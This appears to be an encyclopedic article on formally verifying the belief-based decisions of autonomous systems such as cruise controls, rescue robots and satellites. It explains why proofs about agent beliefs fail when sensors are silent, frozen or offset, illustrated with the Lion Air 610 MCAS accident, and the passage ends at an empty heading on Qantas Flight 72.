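# Formal verification of autonomous decisions when sensors fail or mislead

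## How an autonomous system's decisions are verified

Formal verification uses mathematical or exhaustive logical methods to show that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property. An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, unmanned aircraft, satellite or rescue robot, decides for itself what to do and when. Researchers often verify properties about such a system's choices, for example that an unmanned aircraft does not taxi without clearance, or that a cruise control does not speed up unless it has grounds to treat the road ahead as clear.

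This kind of proof requires an identifiable part of the system that makes the decision. Many developers train a statistical model to link a vehicle's inputs directly to its outputs, which leaves no separate decision to examine. Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes a more modular alternative, in which a small, readable program makes the high-level choices. Other components, such as image classifiers and route planners, supply it with information and carry out its commands.

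### From sensor readings to actions

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in an earlier article also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, describe the usual layout of an autonomous system as a stack of three layers. The bottom layer is hardware, such as sensors, motors and brakes. The middle layer is continuous control, the software that holds a speed or follows a path by making many small corrections. The top layer is the decision-making program, which researchers call the agent. On an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot can fly to a destination once the agent has picked one, and the agent is needed again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens. Because each layer suits a different kind of analysis, engineers test the hardware in real environments, study the control software with mathematics and simulation, and reserve formal verification for the agent.

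Sensors produce numbers, but the agent works with statements that are either present or absent, so software has to convert the numbers into statements. This conversion is called the abstraction step. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) includes the code of an abstraction step for a car's cruise control. The code passes the statement "at speed limit" to the agent if the car's speed is above the limit, and withdraws it if the speed later falls below the limit. It converts any pressure on the brake pedal into the statement "driver brakes".

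The statement "safe" condenses a good deal more. Dennis and colleagues took its definition from an earlier proof about motorway driving by Loos and colleagues. Leaving one term in words, the condition is

x_f + v_f² / 2b + R < x_l + v_l² / 2B

where x and v are the position and speed of the following car (f) and the leading car (l), b is the weakest braking to expect of the follower, B is the hardest braking possible for the leader, and R is an allowance for what the follower may do before it reacts. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with b at 5 and B at 10 metres per second squared. The follower then needs 90 metres to stop and the leader 45, so the gap must exceed 45 metres plus R. Two positions and two speeds go in, and one yes or no comes out.

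The agent stores the statements it receives as beliefs. It uses these beliefs to select an action, such as "accelerate", and sends the action's name back to the lower layers, which convert it into throttle or brake pressure. The car then moves, the sensors take new readings, and the loop repeats.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a smaller version of the same structure, a safety system for a wheeled inspection robot intended for nuclear sites. The robot measures distance with a lidar, a sensor that uses laser light. If the smallest distance in a scan is under five centimetres, the abstraction step adds the belief "too close". The agent's only plan is to stop the robot when that belief appears.

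### Programs made of beliefs, goals and plans

These agents follow the belief-desire-intention model, which began as a philosophical theory of practical reasoning and later became a style of programming. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms don't imply that the agent has a mind. "The agent believes it is safe" means that the statement "safe", which may be false, is in the program's store or follows from what is there.

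The programmer's main work is writing plans. A plan has a trigger (a new goal, or a belief that has just appeared or disappeared), a guard (conditions on the agent's beliefs) and a body (the steps to take). In an example from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, the trigger is the goal of eating, and the guard requires the agent to believe that it has money and no food. The steps in the body are to go to the shop, buy food, bring it home, eat it, and add the belief that the agent has eaten. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design in which people write all the plans in advance for a particular mission, and the agent follows one until new information triggers another.

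In each cycle, the program polls for new inputs, updates its beliefs, selects an intention, finds a plan whose trigger and guard fit, and carries out one step of that plan. A guard can also require that the agent does *not* believe something. These languages treat a missing statement as false, so an agent that has received no information about the brake pedal reasons as if the driver's foot were off it.

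### Why model checking suits decisions better than motion

Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a program or model to see whether a property can fail. Dennis illustrates it with an agent that has one plan to stop if there is an obstacle and another to follow the path if there is one. The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The obstacle and the path can each be present or absent, which gives four cases, few enough to check by hand. If both are present and the programmer has given the plans the wrong priority, the agent drives on. According to Dennis, errors of this type, where several things happen at once and the program handles the combination badly, are typical of what the method finds.

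The exploration is feasible because the agent seldom uses the exact value of a sensor reading. Its choice may depend on whether a speed has passed a threshold, but other software makes that comparison and gives the agent the result. This leaves a finite, though sometimes large, set of combinations to explore.

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a checker cannot examine their values one at a time. Computer scientists model systems that mix continuous change with discrete switching as hybrid automata, which have a finite set of modes, each with equations for how the quantities change. The basic question is reachability, or whether the automaton can ever reach a given (usually bad) state. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, proved that this question is undecidable for several slight generalisations of one restricted class, which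 means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to an automaton with ordinary clocks is enough to make it undecidable. Tools exist for simpler classes, but Dennis and colleagues report that they work poorly when the decision-making becomes complicated.

Properties of motion can still be proved. Loos and colleagues proved their safe-distance condition with a theorem prover, a program that helps a person construct a mathematical argument. Theorem proving gives stronger and more general results than model checking, but it takes time and skilled users. Dennis and colleagues therefore accept the theorem about distances and use model checking to show that the agent complies with it.

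This line of work uses a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder. Unlike many model checkers, which examine a simplified model of a program, it runs the program itself on a modified Java virtual machine that can back up and try another path. At a random choice, it explores both outcomes. If an execution violates the property being checked, the checker returns that execution as a counterexample, which shows the programmer how the failure happens. Checking real code is typically much slower than checking a model.

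### "Always", "eventually" and "the agent believes"

A model checker needs the property in a form without ambiguity. The properties here use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, together with an operator for belief:

- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later moment.
- B_car p, "the car believes p": p follows from the beliefs that the car's agent currently holds.

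The order of the time operators changes a formula's meaning. □◇p means that no matter how much time has passed, p will be true again, while ◇□p means that from some moment on, p is always true.

Benjumea and colleagues verified the property □(B too_close → ◇ B stopped), which means that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that it has stopped. This is weaker than their written requirement, which was that the robot stop immediately. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and the checker they used cannot express one. They acknowledge the gap and leave timing to future work.

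### The cruise-control agent

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, use a cruise control small enough to follow by hand. The agent receives four statements: "safe" (it is safe to accelerate), "at speed limit", "driver brakes" and "driver accelerates". Each is present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs at every step. The agent starts with the goal of reaching the speed limit, and one rule governs when it may speed up on its own account:

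`can_accelerate :- safe, not driver_accelerates, not driver_brakes`

The agent may accelerate if it believes "safe" and does not believe that the driver is accelerating or braking. When this rule holds and the car is not already accelerating or at the limit, the agent drops any belief that it is braking, records that it is accelerating, and gives the command to accelerate. Otherwise it waits. Other plans respond to changes. If the agent loses the belief "safe" while the driver is not braking, and it does not already believe the car is braking, it records "braking" and brakes. It also brakes if the driver presses the brake. If the driver presses the accelerator, the agent accelerates only if it believes "safe" and the driver is not also braking.

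The property that Ferrando and colleagues verified is

□( B_car safe → □◇( B_car safe ∨ B_car braking ) )

Once the car has believed that it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. It may at times believe neither, but not forever. The formula applies only after the car has believed it is safe because the agent's braking plan responds to the loss of that belief, so an agent that never held it might never brake. Ferrando and colleagues say they would prefer a system that had to start in a safe state, but that they left this requirement out to keep the example simple. The formula covers only the car's beliefs, so it does not by itself establish anything about the actual distance to the car in front.

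To check the property, the model checker needs an environment model, which describes the inputs and surroundings the agent might meet. The most cautious model allows every possibility. Each time the agent would query its sensors, the checker instead generates every subset of the four statements and opens a branch for each (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*).

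In one branch, the first input is "safe" alone. The rule succeeds and the agent accelerates. At the next poll this branch splits into sixteen, and "safe" is missing in eight of them. In four of those eight the driver is not braking, and the plan for losing "safe" applies the brakes. In the other four the driver is braking, and the plan for the brake pedal applies them. All eight lead to the belief "braking", as the property requires.

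In the code, every plan that withdraws "braking" has "safe" among its conditions, which makes the general result plausible too but does not prove it. The agent carries out a plan one step at a time and polls for inputs between steps, so "safe" can be withdrawn partway through a plan that required it at the start. Checking all such interleavings by hand is hard, since six polls allow 16⁶ input sequences, or nearly seventeen million. The checker can still finish because many sequences lead to the same program state, and it need not explore a state twice.

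Developers can shrink the search by assuming that some inputs never occur. If they assume that no driver presses both pedals at once, for example, they can leave out four of the sixteen inputs. The proof then holds only for drivers who never press both pedals at once.

### Static and dynamic checks

All of this verification is static, meaning that it is done before the system runs. A static check covers every behaviour of the program or model examined, including combinations of events that might never occur in years of driving. It covers only those parts of the outside world that the environment model includes.

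In a dynamic check, or runtime verification, a program called a monitor compares the actual behavior of the system and its surroundings with a formal specification, usually during operation. The monitor checks only the execution that actually occurs, but it can detect events that no environment model allowed for and can work without a model of the system. If it reports a problem, the system needs a fallback, such as a safe stop or a handover to a person.

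The two kinds of check also differ in which properties they can decide. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors with three possible verdicts: true, false and unknown. The third is necessary because a monitor observes only the run so far, while many properties concern the whole future. The cruise control's property is an extreme case. If the agent has believed neither "safe" nor "braking" for an hour, the formula has not yet failed, because either belief might appear in the next second. An hour of perfect behaviour cannot confirm it either, because the beliefs might lapse afterwards and never return. A monitor with no model of the agent would therefore return "unknown" for as long as the car ran, although a model checker can settle the question before the first journey. A monitor can detect violations of a rule such as "the agent accelerates only when it believes it is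 safe", which Dennis and colleagues proved for an earlier version of the agent, because one offending acceleration is enough for the verdict "false".

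## What a proof about decisions guarantees, and what it assumes about sensors

Formal verification of a safety-critical system usually aims at a property of the form □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". For autonomous agents, Dennis and colleagues check a different property:

□ B_agent ¬bad

They paraphrase the replacement property as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". For a cruise control, "bad" might be a gap too short to stop in. Proving the usual property would mean showing that the real gap is never too short. Proving the replacement only requires examining the agent's program, because that is where the beliefs are.

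The formula requires the agent to believe that nothing bad is happening, while the paraphrase also allows the agent to have no belief either way. This difference disappears for these agents because they treat a missing statement as false. An agent that never receives any information about danger therefore satisfies the property.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster apply the same idea to the goals an agent adopts. Writing I for "the agent intends", they require

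B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

### Why verify beliefs instead of outcomes

One practical reason to prove theorems about beliefs is that nobody has an exact model of the world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. Engineers can improve their models of roads, weather and other drivers, but these will always be approximations. Dennis and colleagues add that if engineers build a detailed simulation of the surroundings into the model that the checker explores, their assumptions end up in its code, where users of the result, and even the modellers, may overlook them. A theorem about beliefs leaves these assumptions out, so anyone who wants a conclusion about the world has to state them explicitly as premises.

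The other reason concerns blame. Suppose one car accelerates although its agent believes the gap is too short, and another accelerates because its agent wrongly believes the gap is long enough. The resulting crashes may be equally bad, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster call only the second agent "innocent". They consider the most crucial part of verification to be showing that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They argue that we judge people in a similar way, accepting that someone behaved safely if they took account of all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could.

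"Deliberately" here means only that the agent chose an option it believed was dangerous, without malice. The cause is usually a programming error, such as plans in the wrong order of priority. Engineers can still use the distinction between deliberate and mistaken choices to decide whether to repair the decision-making program or the parts that supply its beliefs.

### From decisions to outcomes

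To get from a theorem about beliefs to a conclusion about the world, one needs three premises:

- **Correct choices:** for every combination of inputs, the agent chooses an action that is right given what it believes.
- **True beliefs:** what the agent believes matches the facts. This is the sensor assumption.
- **Expected effects:** the agent's actions do what its designers expect them to do.

If all three hold, the outcome is safe. In the cruise control, each has a different source. Dennis and colleagues used model checking to prove the correct-choices premise in the form

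□( A_car accelerate → B_car safe )

where A means that the agent's latest action was the one named. The true-beliefs premise is □(B_car safe → safe), where the second "safe" stands for the distance condition applied to the cars' real positions and speeds. Dennis and colleagues assume this. For expected effects they rely on the theorem by Loos and colleagues that cars obeying the distance condition do not collide, which in turn assumes that the brakes achieve a minimum deceleration and that the car reacts within a fixed time.

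The model checker tries every possible input, but this does not show that the input the agent receives is correct. In the earlier example of the two cars, a reaction allowance R of 10 metres means that the gap must exceed 55 metres. If the gap is really 40 metres but a sensor reports 60, the abstraction step passes "safe" to the agent, and the agent accelerates.

The model checker has already explored this behaviour, in a branch where the input includes "safe". The branch does not record the gap, so real gaps of 60 metres and 40 metres lead to the same branch. Letting the inputs vary freely covers every belief the agent might hold, including false ones, and so establishes that no false belief will make the agent break its own rule. The checker cannot identify which beliefs are false, because its model contains no facts to compare them with.

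Free variation does help when sensing goes wrong, because the checker also tries inputs that seem absurd, such as a report that the driver is braking and accelerating at once. Dennis and colleagues point out that a malfunctioning sensor could send such contradictory information.

For the cruise control, the true-beliefs premise only has to hold in one direction. When the agent believes "safe", the gap must be long enough. If the gap is long enough but the agent lacks that belief, the car may brake or hold back unnecessarily, but it still obeys the distance condition.

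### The search-and-rescue robot

A robot that searches for survivors needs its beliefs to be right in both directions. In an example that Dennis and colleagues programmed, buildings have collapsed in an earthquake, and the robot searches a grid of squares for a buried person. Its sensors are supposed to detect a person who is in the same square. The robot picks a square it has not checked, goes there, and continues until it either detects someone or concludes that the whole area is empty. They verified the property

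□( B can_leave → ( B found ∨ B area_empty ) )

If the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

The robot can satisfy this property and still abandon someone after a single missed detection, perhaps of a person under deep rubble. If it is in a square and has no belief that it sees a person, it records the square as empty and does not choose it again. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this and do not consider the system incorrect, because it made the best decisions it could with the information it had.

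To show that the robot actually finds the person, Dennis and colleagues start from another property that they had model checked. On a grid of three squares by three, if the robot never believes that it sees a person, it will eventually have believed itself to be in each of the nine squares. They then add three assumptions about the world:

- The robot believes it sees a person if, and only if, it is in the same square as the person.
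- The robot believes it is in a square if, and only if, it is really there.
- The person stays in one square.

The conclusion is that the robot will eventually be in the person's square and believe that it sees a person. If the robot ever believes that it sees a person, the sensor assumption puts the two in the same square, so the conclusion holds. Suppose instead that it never believes this. By the model-checked property, it eventually believes that it is in the square where the person is. By the movement assumption it really is there, and by the sensor assumption it must then believe that it sees a person, which contradicts the supposition. Dennis and colleagues also confirmed the result for the nine-square grid with an automated theorem prover.

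The first case uses the sensor assumption to infer a fact from a belief. The second needs the reverse inference, so the assumption has to be an "if, and only if" statement. A false alarm would end the search too early, and a missed detection would leave the person behind.

Even if the sensors work perfectly, the proof fails without the assumption that the survivor stays still, because the survivor could crawl from an unsearched square into one that the robot has already checked.

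The movement assumption is also stronger than it looks. In the published code, the robot adds the belief that it is in the new square just before it sends the command to move there, so the belief does not come from a sensor. If the wheels jammed, the robot could mark off all nine squares without moving. The model-checked properties would still hold, since they concern only the robot's beliefs.

### One requirement, two claims: the satellite

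Sometimes a requirement about the world can be divided between the sensors and the agent. Fisher, Dennis and Webster consider a satellite that has to keep to a particular path around the Earth. They cannot prove that it always believes it is on the path, because something may push it off. Gas venting from a broken fuel line could do so, for example. What they want instead is for the satellite to try to return whenever it leaves the path, and this splits into two claims:

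- If the satellite leaves its path, it eventually recognises that it has: □( ¬on_path → ◇ B ¬on_path ).
- Once it recognises this, it intends to return: □( B ¬on_path → ◇ I on_path ).

The recognition claim is that a satellite that has left its path will come to believe it has. Because this links a fact to a belief, engineers have to support it with evidence about the sensors. The claim about returning is that a satellite with that belief will come to intend to return. This links a belief to an intention, which makes it suitable for model checking. Together the claims imply that whenever the satellite leaves its path, it eventually intends to return, but they set no time limit, so it could drift for a month first. They do not imply that it gets back, which depends on its thrusters and route planning.

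Dennis and colleagues examine a related case, in which a satellite has to take the middle position in a line. They assumed that a request for a route always produces one, and that following the route always leads the satellite to believe that it has arrived. Under these assumptions, the model checker took ten seconds to prove that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position. To conclude that it is really there, they would also have to assume that if the satellite believes it is in the middle, it is in the middle. They leave that assumption to a separate analysis of the sensors.

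When the model included thruster failures, the proven result was weaker and took much more computation. The model checker explored 16,609 states over nearly 80 minutes to show that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken.

### What is the guarantee worth to someone who is hurt?

One objection is that a proof about decisions does not help a person hit by a car that wrongly believed the road was clear. The proof does not limit how often the car's beliefs are wrong. If they are bad enough, a car that always chooses correctly given its beliefs could crash on every journey.

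Some belief properties are even easier to satisfy when the agent notices less. Fisher, Dennis and Webster translate the rule that an aircraft must not taxi without permission as "if the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance". An agent that never believes it is taxiing cannot violate this formula, even if the aircraft is taxiing without clearance.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster answer that when a manufacturer seeks approval for a conventional aircraft, the safety argument usually assumes that the pilot, given appropriate information and capabilities, will act to keep the aircraft safe. The pilot's choices are seldom examined further. If a program replaces the pilot, engineers can examine its choices in detail and prove what they previously had to assume. The researchers acknowledge that this is half of the work. The other half, which they do not attempt, is to find out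 how accurate and reliable the system's beliefs are.

A proof about decisions is useful because programs make bad decisions even on good information, and model checking can find the errors responsible. In the satellite program, model checking exposed cases that simulation and physical testing had missed, such as a report of a newly broken thruster arriving after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. Dennis and colleagues then added plans to handle these cases.

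The answer helps the injured person less. The argument about the pilot also depends on "appropriate information", and a verified program that replaces the pilot would still depend on it. The dependence may even be more serious for the program. A pilot who distrusts an instrument can look out of the window or call the control tower, whereas the cruise-control agent receives four statements and has no plan for checking any of them. For the agent to be as safe as a careful person, other parts of the system have to check those statements.

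### Smith's moonrise

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had made a similar objection to program verification in general. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, begins with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the moon rose and reflected radar signals from the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which then indicated that many Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

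Smith distinguishes a program's relationship to its designers' model of the world from that model's relationship to the world itself. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, but both are written in terms of the same model. The proof therefore shows only that two formal descriptions agree, and Smith proposes calling this "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

Smith illustrates the problem with a program that must factor a number C into A and B. The specification requires only that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the programmer then rules out 1, the program could return −1 and −14. A proof would not reveal either mistake, although Smith thought that programmers often discover them while trying to construct one.

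The Thule alarm fits the three premises closely. A model checker could prove, for every possible input, that a program raises the alarm exactly when it believes missiles are approaching. The moonrise would not affect this proof. The radar detected real echoes, but they came from the moon rather than from missiles, so the true-beliefs premise failed.

Smith also criticised designers who specify a system by its internal actions instead of its external effects. He wrote that they end up proving that a program will raise the voltage on a particular wire, when what matters is that it launches a missile only if the attack is real. Properties about an agent's beliefs are also internal. Dennis and colleagues partly answer this criticism by stating the connection between those beliefs and the world as a separate premise that others can examine.

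Stating a premise does not supply evidence for it. The premise "If the system believes that missiles are coming, then they are" implicitly rules out mistaking the moon for missiles. An engineer could have written it in 1960, but the designers had no reason to test it at moonrise. Smith sees the basic difficulty as the fact that every model leaves things out, and no formal theory can show whether it has left out something important. He thought that most programs earn trust through a period of reliable use in their real setting, and that a proof could add to this experience but not replace it.

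### Fetzer and his critics

Smith was concerned about the world outside the computer, but the philosopher James Fetzer argued that proof could not guarantee even how the computer itself would behave. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, because algorithms are logical structures. But he argued that a running program is part of a physical process, and that we can learn how physical things behave only from experience. He concluded that program verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, "is not even a theoretical possibility".

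If Fetzer is right, the premise that the agent makes correct choices also needs a qualification, because the proof covers only the choices the program makes when the hardware runs it properly. The model checker examines the agent's program, but a faulty processor in the car could issue the command to accelerate when the agent has no belief "safe".

*Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), an angry letter from ten computer scientists to the magazine that had published the article, accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man. The signers said that verification researchers did not promise absolute guarantees about physical machines, and that many technical papers carefully described the limits of their proofs. Fetzer replied that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had made such a promise. Fetzer also restated his own position more narrowly, saying that proofs about abstract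 objects can be conclusive, while verification of physical systems is possible but never conclusive. On this reading, the two sides disagree less about what proofs can do than about what advocates of proofs had claimed.

Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories, later came close to Smith's view. In a column quoted by egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She also wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

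In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) offers a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Suppose a program's specification is logically equivalent to "true", so that any behavior satisfies it. Proving that the program meets it then takes one step of logic, even when the program is running on a real machine. This refutes a claim of complete impossibility, but the proof can be certain about a physical machine only because the specification rules nothing out, and users want specifications that rule out accidents.

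In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise keeps what was right on both sides by treating verification as ordinary applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the real system to the extent that the model fits it. People go wrong when they forget that the model and the system are different, a mistake Barwise calls the Fallacy of Identification. Models of computers fit unusually well because people design computers and understand how they work. Barwise therefore rejects Fetzer's pessimism about proofs that a program carries out its algorithm.

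He was much less confident about proofs that a whole computer system does its job in the world. Such proofs also need a model of the system's surroundings and users, which is far harder to build. He noted that many supposed program errors come from situations the designers did not anticipate. For an autonomous vehicle, this suggests that Smith's gap between the model and the world is a larger problem than Fetzer's gap between a program and its processor.

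In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Lawrence Paulson, who works on formal proof, argued that Fetzer's case succeeds only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Paulson says that every simplifying assumption in a proof needs attention, though not necessarily more proof. His example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions are all verified. Its developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations that it does not cover, and properties that depend on timing.

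In the cruise control, the assumption that needs the most attention is that "safe" is true when the agent believes it. Dennis and colleagues think it highly probable that nobody can guarantee correct sensor data, although a sensor may well come with a stated probability of being right.

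## Sensor faults and how they defeat a verified decision

A sensor has a fault when it does not behave as specified. Suppose a distance sensor must give ten readings a second, each within half a metre of the true gap. It is faulty if a reading is five metres out or if it stops reporting, but not if its readings scatter at random within the half metre. "Sensor" here includes the wiring and electronics that deliver the reading, because the decision-making program receives only their final output.

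### Seven kinds of fault

A fault matters when it gives a verified agent a false belief or keeps it from forming a true one. For the cruise control, we can use the distance condition to work out which of these a fault does. In the earlier example of two cars at 30 metres per second, "safe" is true when the gap exceeds 55 metres.

- Silence: no readings arrive. The agent either lacks a belief it should have or keeps an old one, depending on how the abstraction step treats missing data.
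- Frozen value: the sensor repeats one reading. If that reading is 60 metres, the agent goes on believing "safe" however close the cars get.
- Constant offset: every reading is wrong by the same amount. If the sensor adds 10 metres, the agent falsely believes "safe" when the true gap is between 45 and 55 metres. If it subtracts 10 metres, the agent lacks a true belief between 55 and 65. At other distances the offset changes nothing.
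- Drift: the offset grows. A sensor that gains one metre a month passes its first tests and reaches the 10-metre error ten months later.
- Spikes: brief, large errors interrupt correct readings. If the gap is 40 metres and one reading says 200, the agent can believe "safe" for a single poll, which may be long enough for it to give the command to accelerate.
- Saturation: the true quantity lies outside the sensor's range, so the sensor reports its limit. If a speed sensor stops at 40 metres per second and the car is doing 50, the abstraction step calculates a stopping distance of 160 metres instead of 250.
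- Delay: the reading is correct but old. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second and the data arrive a second late, the real gap is 10 metres shorter than the reported one.

Saturation does not clearly fit the definition of a sensor fault, because a sensor that reports its maximum when the true value is higher may be meeting its specification. In that case, the mistake lies with whoever chose the sensor or wrote the software that reads it.

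### A dead brake-pedal sensor

Ferrando and colleagues published rules for the cruise-control agent in a language that treats a missing statement as false. The rules are short enough to show what happens when a sensor reports nothing.

Suppose the brake-pedal sensor has failed, so the statement "driver brakes" never arrives. The car is below the speed limit and has a long enough gap ahead. The driver presses the brake because a child is about to step off the pavement.

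1. The agent's input is "safe" alone.
2. The rule for `can_accelerate` requires "safe", which is present. It also requires that "driver accelerates" and "driver brakes" be absent, and they are. The rule succeeds.
3. The agent has the goal of reaching the speed limit and does not believe it is already accelerating. The plan for that goal applies, and the agent gives the command to accelerate.
4. The plan for responding to the pedal has the arrival of "driver brakes" as its trigger. The statement never arrives, so the plan never runs.

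The agent therefore commands acceleration while the driver is braking. The car's response depends on whether the pedal also works the brakes directly, which is outside the program.

Nothing in this run violates the properties that researchers verified for the cruise control. The agent accelerates only while it believes "safe", and that belief is even true, because the gap to the car in front is long enough. The premise □(B_car safe → safe) holds as well. A guarantee that the car never accelerates against the driver's wishes would need another premise, which runs from the fact to the belief:

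□( driver_brakes → B_car driver_brakes )

If a rule applies only when the agent believes a statement, the statement must be true whenever the agent believes it. The distance sensor must therefore never cause a false "safe". If a rule applies only when the agent does not believe a statement, the agent must believe that statement whenever it is true, so the pedal sensor must never miss a press.

### A silent "safe" signal

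Now suppose the pedal sensor works but the distance sensor has sent no readings from the start. The rule for `can_accelerate` fails at its first condition, so the agent waits and the car does not accelerate.

The agent does not brake either, because losing the belief "safe" triggers braking, and the agent never held that belief. If the car was already moving when the agent took over, the agent does not command it to slow down.

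If the sensor stops sending readings during the journey, the result depends on the abstraction step. If that step then withdraws "safe", the agent brakes unless the driver is already braking. If it acts only on new readings, "safe" stays in place and the effect is the same as with a frozen sensor.

### How the wording of a condition decides which way a fault fails

The two silent sensors have opposite effects because the rule requires "safe" to be present and "driver brakes" to be absent. A programmer could reverse either condition. If the pedal sensor sent "brake released" whenever the pedal was up, the rule could be

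`can_accelerate :- safe, not driver_accelerates, brake_released`

and a dead pedal sensor would prevent acceleration. If the distance sensor sent "obstacle" instead of "safe", the rule could be

`can_accelerate :- not obstacle, not driver_accelerates, not driver_brakes`

and a car with no working sensors at all would have permission to speed up.

For protective actions, the effect of the wording is reversed. A plan that brakes when "driver brakes" arrives will not brake if the sensor is silent, but it can respond to silence if it is written to brake when "safe" disappears. The nuclear inspection robot described earlier stops when the belief "too close" appears, so if its lidar stopped sending data, that plan alone would not stop the robot.

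With the cautious wording, a broken pedal sensor can stop the car from accelerating, which may be a hazard in a fast lane. Designers could keep both "driver brakes" and "brake released" to let the agent tell a report of "no" from a missing report, but this would double the possible inputs at each step from 16 to 32. Rewording also doesn't help when a sensor is stuck at the wrong value. If "brake released" freezes at true, the agent still accelerates while the driver is braking.

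### A "safe" signal frozen at true

Suppose the car is travelling at the speed limit of 30 metres per second and a lorry is stopped 150 metres ahead. The car needs 90 metres to stop, and the reaction allowance brings the required gap to 100 metres. The distance sensor has frozen on a reading from when the road was clear.

1. Every input contains "safe", so B_car safe is true at every moment.
2. The formula B_car safe ∨ B_car braking is therefore also true at every moment, whether or not the car brakes.
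3. Since the formula is always true, it is always eventually true. The verified property □( B_car safe → □◇( B_car safe ∨ B_car braking ) ) holds for the whole run.
4. The only plan that brakes without the driver has the removal of "safe" as its trigger. "Safe" is never removed, so the plan never runs.
5. The agent believes it is at the speed limit, so it maintains its speed.

After 1.7 seconds the gap falls below 100 metres and "safe" becomes false. After five seconds the car hits the lorry at full speed. The run satisfies the property before the collision and would keep satisfying it for as long as the program ran, so a monitor checking only this formula would find no violation.

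The fault has made the property easier to satisfy, because with a frozen sensor the agent keeps the belief "safe" and the formula stays true without any action. With a working sensor, the agent would lose that belief as the lorry gets closer and have to brake to keep the formula true.

The driver can still press the brake, which triggers the other braking plan. But if the driver slows the car and then releases the pedal, the car is below the speed limit and "safe" is still among the agent's beliefs, so the rule for `can_accelerate` succeeds again and the agent accelerates towards the lorry.

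### Lion Air Flight 610: a constant offset

Accident investigators have reconstructed similar chains of events in aircraft and spacecraft. The three cases below show software acting on false inputs, not proofs failing. These systems calculated with numbers instead of named statements, so "belief" here means the value the software used.

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the role of a function called MCAS. MCAS used the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail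 to push the nose down.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. An engineer had replaced the left sensor the day before, and the new one read about 21° too high. Two minutes after take-off, the left sensor read 18° and the right one −3°.

MCAS began to push the nose down once the pilots had retracted the flaps. The captain could reverse each push with switches on the control column, which also reset MCAS, but it was designed to push again if the measured angle was still high five seconds later. In the last six and a half minutes of the flight, MCAS activated more than twenty times. The captain countered most of these pushes, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than a minute, and the aircraft dived.

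MCAS acted as specified on a false angle-of-attack reading, so the true-beliefs premise failed. The expected-effects premise failed too. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully reverse each unwanted push, so it judged repeated activations no worse than one. It rated the hazard "major", a category that did not require detailed fault analysis, and its simulator tests did not include a falsely high angle of attack. The crew of the previous flight survived the same fault by switching off the stabiliser motor, but they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem.

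The offset was a sensor fault, but the design was also at fault because it let one sensor command the stabiliser when a second was available for comparison. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display an alert if the two sensors' angles differed by 10° or more for ten seconds. By mistake, the software enabled the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had chosen that display, and Lion Air was not one of them.

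The left sensor's history also shows why a plausible wrong value can be worse than an obvious failure. The old sensor had triggered out-of-range messages, and speed and altitude warnings had appeared on the captain's display, so the engineer replaced it. The new sensor had a 21° error, but its value was within range and the aircraft's electronics accepted it. KNKT found that the standard installation test could have detected the error, but investigators could not establish that the engineer had carried out the test successfully.

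A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an online aviation-safety library, reports that investigators again attributed the loss of control to a false angle reading from a single source. Boeing (2019) said it had redesigned MCAS to act only if both sensors agree, and only once.

### Qantas Flight 72: spikes

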